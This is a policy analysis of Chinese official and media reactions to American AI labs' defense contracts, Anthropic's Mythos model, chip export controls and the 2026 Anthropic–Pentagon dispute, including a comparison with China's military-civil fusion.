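The best evidence that a civilian model can worry Beijing concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. The Pentagon had already banned Anthropic from military work, so Mythos was not the product of a defense contract in any ordinary sense.

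A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Anthropic's Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not afford to leave in American hands alone, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). In June 2026, 360 announced that it had developed its own tools to match Mythos (*China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, AsiaOne, 2026).

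360, a Chinese company, saw an American product, said China needed the same thing and announced its own within about two months. This looks like a clear example of action and reaction, but two months is suspiciously fast, and 360 may have renamed work already under way. It also sells security software, so it gains when people are frightened.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen, who has no product to sell, made the claim in an article for the journal of China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen thought such capabilities put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. A minister naming two labs' models in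 print was a stronger reaction than the spokesman's answer about the Pentagon, but the models were only one of several concerns in the article. Chen's first warning was about AI and the party's political security, and the article also covered American technology controls and AI's effect on military operations.

A hacking model is threatening even without a defense contract because it needs very little conversion for military use. Finding a flaw to fix it takes the same work as finding one to exploit it, so in Jervis's terms the defensive and offensive versions are identical. Chinese officials may know this from experience. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic had accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations.

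American officials have also treated these models as strategic weapons. In June 2026 the administration placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The administration lifted the ban on foreign users two weeks later without a public explanation. CIA director John Ratcliffe has since compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", which is close to what Zhou said in Beijing.

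But Mythos is less civilian than it first appears. The National Security Agency, America's main electronic spying agency and part of the Pentagon, has been using versions of it on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Axios had reported the NSA's testing by May 12, before Zhou and Chen made their statements, so both could have known about it. Their remarks were about what the model can do, and they might have been just as worried if the NSA had never used it. No one can tell from this case, because the American military was already using the model when they spoke.

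A lab's dispute with the Pentagon may do little to reassure anyone abroad. The NSA was still trying out Anthropic's strongest hacking model against Chinese networks even after the company had lost its place in Maven.

### What the labs say about China

Some labs have also campaigned to keep China behind, Anthropic most openly. In September 2025 it barred companies worldwide that are majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models. That December its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy in the Biden White House, urged Washington to keep Nvidia's H200 chip out of China, but Trump decided within days to allow its sale there.

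Anthropic published its *2028* paper on May 14, 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. It argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" just as AI becomes capable of changing the balance of power among nations. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further. It proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, so a Chinese reader could have found it alarming before the company had announced any military customers.

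Labs may have good reasons for this advocacy. Anthropic argues that a Chinese lead would help an authoritarian government repress its people and threaten others, and that talks on safety will go better if America is well ahead. The second point has a little support. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the New York Times that Chinese officials seem more interested in discussing limits on AI than on nuclear arms because "they realize there is a gap". Some of these officials have raised arms control privately.

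China's public response has been hostile. After the White House accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale in April 2026, China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). On August 30 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The post's main complaint, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), was that Washington wanted China to accept "an order partly defined by American companies".

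Two weeks later Amodei published another essay, warning that America and the rest of the world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. The foreign ministry replied on September 14. In the Chinese report carried by the PLA's news site 中国军网, a reporter had asked about calls by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for slower AI development, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. The question doesn't mention chips, though The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents the reply as an answer to Amodei's support for chip controls.

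Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that AI matters to the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) translates the rest of his answer as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve no one's interest. The original Chinese is slightly milder, closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Guo did not mention the labs' military work.

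Together, these events come close to a natural experiment. From spring 2026 Anthropic was banned from Pentagon contracts, while OpenAI, Google and xAI were expanding theirs. Beijing's anger still fell mainly on Anthropic, although it should have shifted toward the other three if contracts were its main concern. The comparison is messy because Anthropic also had Mythos, had been part of Maven during the Iran war and was still supplying the NSA. But a lab's position on China seems to affect how Chinese officials and state media treat it at least as much as its position on defense work does.

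The advocacy may also affect the people who build Chinese AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Liu gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, and online comments from Chinese technologists were overwhelmingly supportive. The PLA uses DeepSeek's models, so an American chief executive's essay could lead to better Chinese military software without any Pentagon involvement. One blog post is weak evidence for this, and Liu would presumably have written fast code for another employer otherwise.

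### Whether Beijing can tell these things apart

The biggest difficulty for this position is that chip controls were military policy from the beginning. The Commerce Department justified the October 2022 rules partly on the grounds that China was using advanced chips to build weapons and to make military decisions faster and more accurately. China's countermeasures have also targeted military uses. Its December 2024 mineral ban came with a ban on selling any dual-use goods to American military users, and its October 2025 rare earth rules required case-by-case review of exports for AI with potential military uses.

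The labs also link chip controls to defense work. In the same testimony, Chhabra asked for stricter chip controls and called it "critical" that Washington bring the best capabilities of all the American frontier labs to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing tend to look for evidence of a coordinated plot against China and often miss disagreements among Americans. Analysts with that habit would see Chhabra's testimony as such evidence.

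At a conference in Malaysia, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and promised that China would never let any country "achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He also suggested that China's hold on rare earths could limit what the American military does with AI. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but he treated civilian dominance, military use and mineral controls as one subject.

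The Chinese analyst from the earlier example can show what this does to the value of a contract as a signal. The analyst again starts with a 0.5 chance that the United States is aggressive. Suppose an aggressive United States would impose chip controls with probability 0.9 and a peaceful one with probability 0.3. The gap is wide because controls are costly: Nvidia warned that the H20 restrictions could cost it $8 billion in one quarter, and a government with no quarrel with China would hesitate to impose that on its own company. After seeing the controls, the analyst's estimate rises to

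(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If the labs' contracts have the same probabilities as before (0.95 and 0.8), they then raise it only to 0.78. With these invented numbers, the controls account for nearly all of the increase, as the third position holds.

But the analyst might read the contracts differently once the controls are in place. Buying good software looks less normal when the sellers are also asking Washington to hold China back. If the analyst thinks a peaceful United States would do that with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.85, so the same contracts now add 10 points. Chip controls can therefore make the labs' defense work seem less important, because Beijing already expects the worst, or more important, because they make that work look hostile. The effect depends on how Chinese analysts reason, and the public evidence on that is mostly anecdotal.

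A lab without defense contracts would probably still look threatening to Beijing, and so would America if it dropped the chip controls and kept its lead in models, or if it lost that lead and kept its submarines. This argument is too easy to make, because when several causes are each enough to alarm a rival, removing any one changes little, and anyone responsible for one can point to the others.

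The policy that worries Beijing most may not be the one that most speeds up its military AI. Chip controls anger Beijing and encourage it to build its own chip industry, but they also deprive Chinese developers, including those who supply the PLA, of computing power. Chhabra told the Senate that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" China's AI development. If so, the controls may so far have slowed the PLA's programs on balance. The labs' defense contracts worry Beijing less, but they don't take chips away from the PLA, so even a small reaction to them would speed up those programs on balance.

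## What Chinese officials and experts have said about the labs' military work

Chinese officials have complained about chip controls since 2022 but have said much less about American labs' work for the Pentagon. The claim that this work accelerates a military AI race depends partly on whether the Chinese government notices it and what it concludes about American intentions. The officials' few statements, and writing by Chinese experts and journalists, provide some evidence on both questions.

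Some of these sources carry more authority than others, but none of them decides what the PLA buys. Spokespeople for the foreign and defense ministries give the government's position, usually in prepared language. PLA Daily belongs to the armed forces, but its signed articles on military theory are closer to professional debate than to orders. Xinhua, China Daily and Global Times are state media that pass on official positions and add their own commentary. University experts sometimes advise the government but also write to advance their careers, and commercial news sites publish mainly to attract readers.

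### Little from officials in 2024 and 2025

Chinese officials seem to have said little when the labs first took up defense work. An English-language search found no Chinese reactions to Meta opening Llama to the US military in November 2024, and a Chinese-language search found none to OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, announced a month later. But these were only two searches, and neither returned any pages from the ministries or PLA Daily from 2024 or 2025 on any subject, so a statement could easily exist in an archive that search engines cover badly. No search covered the July 2025 contracts, and officials may have commented on those.

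If officials were silent about Meta, they may have been embarrassed rather than indifferent. Days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that PLA-linked researchers had used Llama. Dawn ran the story as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). A spokesperson who then objected to American soldiers using Llama would have invited questions about the Chinese researchers' use of it.

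Chinese business journalists covered the American contracts as a business story. TMTPost's *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot* attributes OpenAI's June 2025 contract mostly to the company's need for money. It cites slowing commercial growth, rising training costs, and an investor who called government clients the most dependable source of revenue for AI companies. The article gives one sentence to the executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir who had just become Army Reserve officers. It uses "AI arms race in Washington" to mean competition among American companies for contracts, and gives little sense of a plan against China.

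Chinese academics were more worried, but about American military AI in general rather than the labs' work in particular. In the Shanghai journal Global Review, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) argued that the American turn to military AI would prompt other countries to make similar changes, and that China should watch closely and prepare. They wrote this before most of the labs' defense deals.

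Ding and Jiang (2025) went further in the same journal, arguing in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* that Washington is letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones. They say this makes a preemptive nuclear strike more tempting in a crisis and could set off an arms race in AI weapons. In their Chinese abstract, they recommend that China greatly raise its ability to fight with AI. They also recommend global rules for military AI and more cooperation with the United States.

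The article is the plainest Chinese statement from these years of the action-reaction argument that China should do more because of what America is doing. But it is poor evidence against the labs, because it came out in March 2025, before the Pentagon's contracts with them, and is mainly concerned with the dangers of AI in nuclear forces. The two scholars who wrote it also can't set PLA policy, and the PLA was already doing what they recommended.

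### The power-grid report and the "Terminator" answer

Chinese officials made their two clearest statements nine days apart in March 2026, while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude.

On March 2, Shenzhen TV asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about media reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks. AI tools would look for flaws that the United States could exploit in a war. The talks may or may not have led to contracts. The ministry posted an English text of the exchange on March 3.

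In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), spokesperson Mao called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace and objected that Washington "even asks major tech companies to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets". Mao said China had expressed its "deep concern" to the American side "through multiple channels" and would ensure its cybersecurity "with all measures necessary". The state-run China Daily published a story on the remarks the same afternoon, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026).

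Critics of the labs can cite this statement because in it a Chinese government official calls AI companies' work aimed at China a threat. Unlike a chatbot for travel forms, reconnaissance of a foreign power grid has no innocent explanation. Later reporting suggests that the worry was reasonable, since by May the National Security Agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos model as a tool for finding weaknesses in Chinese and other networks.

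But Mao also said that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure, and "pre-positioning" there (planting access for later use), before the development of AI. So even in its most direct complaint, the ministry presented the labs as adding to an existing threat. Mao directed the objection at the government that asks for the labs' help, and did not name a company or call on any company to refuse.

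Shenzhen TV's question to Mao quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the planned reconnaissance "a response to what’s coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". Mao replied that the Americans had been doing this for years. Each side described its own conduct as a reaction to the other's, as the spiral model would predict. An aggressor would say the same, so the exchange doesn't help much in choosing between the models.

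On March 11, a reporter asked defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin about the Pentagon's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran and its demand that technology companies let the military use their AI without restriction. According to the ministry's bilingual text, Jiang criticized unrestricted military use of AI, its use to violate other countries' sovereignty, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these could make technology run out of control, and that "a dystopia depicted in the American film The Terminator could one day come true." He also said China opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance".

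The English version says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", but the Chinese version says only that humans should lead in military uses of AI. Xinhua's English report opened with human control of weapons and left out the Terminator reference that Chinese readers saw. Foreign readers therefore got what sounded like a commitment, rather than the milder principle in the Chinese text.

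Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, so the company and the Chinese defense ministry were asking for a similar limit that month, although Jiang Bin did not mention Anthropic. Chinese state media have nonetheless been hostile to Anthropic, which suggests that a lab's position on autonomous weapons does little to improve its standing in Beijing.

### Milder answers by September

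The labs' work expanded after March, but Chinese commercial media treated the May agreements on classified networks and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil as ordinary technology news. 财联社's *美国防部与7家AI公司达成协议* (2026) is a short wire item relaying the Pentagon's May announcement. It lists seven companies because the Pentagon added Oracle later.

IT之家's *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026) presents the Pentagon's custom versions of ChatGPT and Grok as office software for documents, logistics and supply chains. The site, whose source was the Pentagon's website, put in bold the statement that neither model may be used for combat operations or targeting.

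Official comment on military AI, and on the American labs, also became less pointed.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Occasion | What the speaker criticized |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Mao Ning, foreign ministry | Reported AI reconnaissance of Chinese power grids | Washington's use of technology companies for military ends |
| March 11 | Jiang Bin, defense ministry | Pentagon demands on AI companies; AI in Venezuela and Iran | Unrestricted military AI and the pursuit of dominance |
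| July 30 | Jiang Bin | A claim that China wants rules that would hold back American military AI | "Weaponizing" AI and starting a new arms race |
| September 14 | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Lab chiefs' remarks on a slowdown and a Chinese lead | Threat narratives |
| September 16 | Dong Jun, defense minister | Speech at the Xiangshan security forum in Beijing | Exclusive blocs and zero-sum thinking |
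| September 24 | Jiang Bin | Reports of wide American military use of AI | No country or company |
| September 26 | Foreign ministry spokesperson | The American switch to the term "super intelligence" | Nothing |

In these statements, only Mao objects to what companies do for the American military. In July, according to Xinhua's Chinese report, Jiang Bin rejected the suggestion that China itself was using talk of rules as a weapon. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* reports a speech in which Dong Jun called for cooperation on AI, space and the deep sea.

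The September 24 answer is the best one to compare with March, because the same spokesman was again responding to a question about American forces using AI in military operations. According to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026), Jiang Bin said that humans should lead in military uses of AI, that weapons should always stay under human control and that international rules should apply. He no longer mentioned The Terminator or dominance. The Chinese text now included the clause about controlling weapons, which had appeared only in the English text in March.

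That day, Jiang Bin was also asked about an American official's confirmation that the United States has weapons in orbit. Jiang replied that Washington was turning space into a battlefield and would only intensify an arms race there, according to the defense ministry's transcript (国防部, 2026). Jiang's reported answer on AI included no comparable criticism of the United States.

Diplomacy probably explains the change. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at length when they met in September. On September 26, according to 中国军网, the foreign ministry declined to mock the phrase "super intelligence" and said it respected the American wording and hoped to seek consensus.

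Official criticism weakened between March and September, even as millions of military staff got access to more of the labs' models. This suggests that such criticism is a poor measure of alarm. The March statements are therefore weaker evidence of fear than they look on their own, and September's polite tone is equally weak evidence that Beijing had stopped worrying. A single answer from the defense ministry is also a small sample, and later briefings may have been harsher.

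### How Chinese commentators read the Anthropic dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon drew much more Chinese commentary than the contracts had. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveys articles from official, semi-official and social media a few weeks into the dispute. Many expressed glee that Washington was restricting Anthropic on national security grounds after the company had long warned Washington about Chinese AI.

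The survey's recurring theme is that the state prevails over company ethics. Several commentators blamed American AI companies for strengthening the government's claim to control their technology. To win contracts and favorable rules, they argued, the companies had told Washington that the technology was vital to national security. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese researcher, said that "national security" had become "a political tool aimed at making enterprises serve its own interests". In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when a model reached certain danger thresholds, which others took as proof that company principles give way under pressure.

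US officials have warned for years that Chinese companies can't be trusted abroad because Chinese law obliges them to help the intelligence services. Some of the commentators made a similar argument about American AI, asking why anyone should trust it if Washington can compel access to Claude. The Chinese government wants foreigners to buy Chinese technology, so it gains from the idea that American companies are no more independent than Chinese ones. The Atlantic Council likewise notes that it suits Beijing to portray American AI policy as chaotic and American military AI as dangerous. The survey doesn't count its articles, so it can't show how common each opinion was.

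Chinese university experts have warned that a rush to put AI into lethal weapons could trigger a global arms race, Yang (2026) reported in China Daily in *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*. Yang's main expert was Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who had co-written the 2025 article that urged China to improve its ability to fight with AI. *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese introduction to the interview, summarizes Jiang's argument that language models are too unpredictable for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, that American practice may stimulate an arms race, and that the major powers should agree on red lines soon.

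Fudan's later study of American military AI, written by Zhang Aoran and published in June 2026, is the most careful Chinese account of how much say the labs have over military use of their models. Zhang argues that the Pentagon weakens any single company's ability to enforce its own rules by using several companies' models at once, because it can give the work to another supplier. In Zhang's account, the real limits then come from government contracts, network access rules and operational needs.

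Zhang's best example is Google's classified agreement, as Reuters described it in April. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. Zhang concludes that company restrictions in such a contract "can function as soft principles rather than binding constraints".

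The Fudan University study is fair to the Pentagon on some points where state media were not. Zhang grants that if companies could set limits inside classified systems, they would be making security decisions without a democratic mandate. The study says public evidence doesn't show that Maven or any large model was responsible for the strike that hit a school in Minab, whereas China's state broadcaster had linked Maven to the strike. Zhang also writes that both countries want faster military decisions and share the risks. Most of the study's advice is for Washington, which it says should keep records of model versions, data sources and human reviews so that investigators can trace mistakes. It does not urge China to arm in response.

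In March the concern had been a state that commands its companies, but by October 2026 Global Times was presenting nearly the opposite concern. It translated an article from The Times of London about a book on Silicon Valley's weapons work. The article warned that venture capital was putting enormous power into private hands and that technology companies might try to steer military decisions. Chinese state media seem willing to print whichever criticism is available, so it would be a mistake to treat either one as Beijing's settled view of how America works.

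### What a refusal would tell Beijing

If Chinese planners believe what the commentators wrote in March, though, a lab's refusal to do military work would reassure them very little. They would expect Washington to force the lab to give way or to buy the same thing from a competitor. Anthropic's case fits this expectation well, since the Pentagon moved its work to other suppliers and the NSA went on using Mythos. There is also the signalling problem described earlier, that a refusal reveals more about the company's character than about the government's.

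The commentators differ on which kinds of restraint by companies could matter. Some in the Atlantic Council's survey thought that companies can choose whether to join defense programs but can't dictate how the military uses their technology afterward. On this view, usage rules in a contract offer no reassurance, but staying out altogether could offer some. Under Zhang's argument about multiple suppliers, the labs could also matter as a group, since the Pentagon can't switch to a competitor if every competitor has refused. Restraint by companies is pointless only on the harshest reading, that Washington can compel any company it likes.

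Beijing would find even a joint refusal hard to verify. Zhang also notes that other countries have few ways to check which models run inside a classified network. The most convincing reassurance would have to come from the American government, which can make commitments about its own forces and could, in principle, let others verify them.

The same belief also makes a contract less alarming. If Beijing assumes that every American lab is already at the Pentagon's disposal, OpenAI's $200 million contract only confirms what it already believed. Critics therefore can't easily argue both that the contracts reveal hostile intent to Beijing and that Beijing thinks the companies have no choice, but they can still point to the capability that a contract adds.

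Chinese planners might naturally think this way, because China's companies have to cooperate with the security services. But the evidence that planners hold this view is commentary written for the public, and much of it is polemical.

### Fear and propaganda

Some of what Chinese officials said in March was clearly meant to embarrass Washington, but the PLA wants the same kinds of tools. Morris and colleagues compare the March 11 statement with PLA articles that treat AI as central to future war, and call Beijing's criticism "ultimately hypocritical". Six weeks after Jiang Bin warned of a scenario like The Terminator, PLA Daily urged the armed forces to turn AI into combat power quickly.

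The fear may be real despite the hypocrisy. A military that wants its own Maven probably thinks Maven works, and so has reason to worry about facing it. The United States and the Soviet Union each denounced the other's nuclear weapons while building their own, and both were frightened. PLA writers also express worry about losing control of AI when they write for their own officers, where they have less to gain from embarrassing Americans.

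The power-grid complaint is the most likely to reflect real alarm. It concerns a specific action against targets inside China, and Mao said Beijing had also raised it with Washington through several channels. A government that only wanted to embarrass Washington would have less reason to complain in private, but the only evidence of the private complaints is Mao's public statement. The Terminator answer is weaker evidence of alarm because it responded to a question about Venezuela, Iran and the ethics of war, and none of the dangers it listed was specific to China.

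PLA Daily should be the best guide to what the armed forces think. Its October articles on American military AI do not name the labs, which suggests that the labs' participation does not especially worry the PLA.

### What Beijing did afterward

Mao did not say what "all measures necessary" would include. The phrase could cover anything from better protection for Chinese power stations to more hacking of American ones. None of China's known steps since then has been an open response to the labs' military work. The sanctions on American AI companies that officials were considering in August were tied to trade. By the end of 2024, the PLA had already asked suppliers for an "active cyber defense" platform, which would help with the danger Mao described.

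Victor Gao, the think-tank official who at the conference in Malaysia accused Washington of militarizing AI, did propose a response. He argued that China's open-source models could help break American dominance, according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese companies were already following this commercial strategy for their own reasons.

Beijing also kept talking to Washington. When the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, two months after the complaints and within weeks of the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies, they decided to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, welcomes the decision and calls on the two countries to develop and govern AI together. The center has worked on AI with the Brookings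 Institution since 2019. The labs' military work may have made Chinese officials more suspicious in the talks or given them a stronger reason to take part, but it did not stop them from agreeing to the dialogue.

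## Whether the United States now has its own military-civil fusion

Washington has long argued that no Chinese technology company is fully civilian, because military-civil fusion gives the PLA access to whatever it builds. Since 2021 American law has required the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies", and a company can be listed as a "military-civil fusion contributor". By 2026 American AI companies had military contracts and executives in uniform, and the US government had threatened one of them, Anthropic, for limiting its cooperation. Some Chinese commentators on that dispute have already applied Washington's argument to American companies.

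If the two systems are alike, Beijing has reason to treat every American lab as a military asset, whether or not it has a defense contract. It might then spy on the labs, sanction them or, in a war, attack their data centers. Washington's complaint about Chinese companies would also be less persuasive, especially to countries deciding whose AI to buy.

### How the Chinese system works

According to McFaul and colleagues, Chinese leaders have been trying to join the defense and civilian economies since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defense policy. Deng mainly wanted the arms makers to help the civilian economy, while Xi wants the two sectors to form an "integrated national strategic system". In 2017 the Communist Party created a commission to run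 the policy, with Xi as its head.

Much of China's military-civil fusion policy is procurement reform. Beijing has lowered barriers for civilian companies bidding on PLA contracts, with mixed success. State firms still win most of the money in CSET's data. For civilian companies, a small public contract can lead to invitation-only work with higher margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation. Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, though its goals seem not to have changed.

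The power to compel comes from other laws. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 requires companies to prepare for mobilization in peacetime and lets the state requisition civilian resources once it mobilizes. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. That duty applies only "in accordance with law", and the statute also requires the agencies to respect people's rights. Beijing cites these limits to argue that foreigners exaggerate the duty. But a company that thought an order went too far would have little recourse, since China's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing suits over acts of state in national defense.

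Chinese company law also requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organizations, and the party's own rules call for one wherever at least three members work. In a state enterprise, the party committee has a say in major decisions. In a private company, it may do little more than hold study sessions, and outsiders can rarely tell how much influence it has.

### The American system on the same points

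| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | State firms win most of the money; most smaller suppliers report no state ownership | Private shareholders own the frontier labs |
| **Power to compel** | Broad duties under intelligence and mobilization laws | Defense Production Act, supply-chain laws, export controls |
| **Freedom to refuse** | No well-known case of an AI company publicly refusing the PLA's terms | A lab may refuse, but Anthropic lost its Pentagon business |
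| **Court review** | Closed for acts of state in national defense | Open, though judges often defer on national security |
| **Staff** | Party organizations inside companies | Executives as reserve officers; lab engineers with security clearances |
| **Data** | Companies must give security agencies data they need for national security | Contracts provide for labs and the Pentagon to share data |

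The nearest American equivalent to the mobilization law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also applies in peacetime. It lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Congress passed it during the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for goods including ventilators and baby formula. In a 2023 executive order, Biden used it to make AI developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

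No court has decided whether the act could force a lab to drop its limits on how customers use a model. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. A lab would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and the government would dispute that.

In practice, the Pentagon has mostly relied on making itself a customer that companies want. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI companies. These leaders generally found the Pentagon an attractive customer, despite contract rules that Bowne considers among the biggest obstacles to working with it. So as recently as 2023, the Pentagon worried that AI companies wouldn't bid.

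Two years later the Army was giving technology executives commissions. U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) announced a reserve unit "designed to fuse cutting-edge tech expertise with military innovation". Its first four members became lieutenant colonels on June 13, 2025:

- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer
- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer
- Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer
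- Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab

The four officers serve part-time as senior advisers and keep their civilian jobs. Their appointments don't amount to a national strategy, and whoever wrote "fuse" may not have been thinking of China. Still, the Pentagon gave OpenAI its $200 million contract within days of making the company's product chief an officer. There is no public evidence that the two were connected, but if a DeepSeek executive took a PLA commission days before the company won a PLA contract, most people in Washington would assume a connection without such evidence.

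### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of what happens when an American lab refuses a Pentagon request. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 the usage rules for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July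 2025 contract.

That fall the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put similar wording in every contract for AI services. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Pentagon officials say Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions, and that months of talks reduced these to the two limits.

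Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth answered that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products someone might sabotage, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

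Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and also barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

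Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, under two separate laws. The next morning Emil Michael, whose four-page memo was the basis for it, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to the uses Anthropic had refused. The contract still lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes".

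The two labs' terms differ in who sets the limits. OpenAI's contract bars the model from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit depends on government rules. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood at signing, even if it later loosens them.

OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices. It operates its own safety software, and its engineers with security clearances help run the system. OpenAI says it is not supplying models with "guardrails off". If the disputed contract text was ever in force, that claim is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's request for minimal refusal rates.

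On March 2, OpenAI announced an additional ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI also told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the two laws can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

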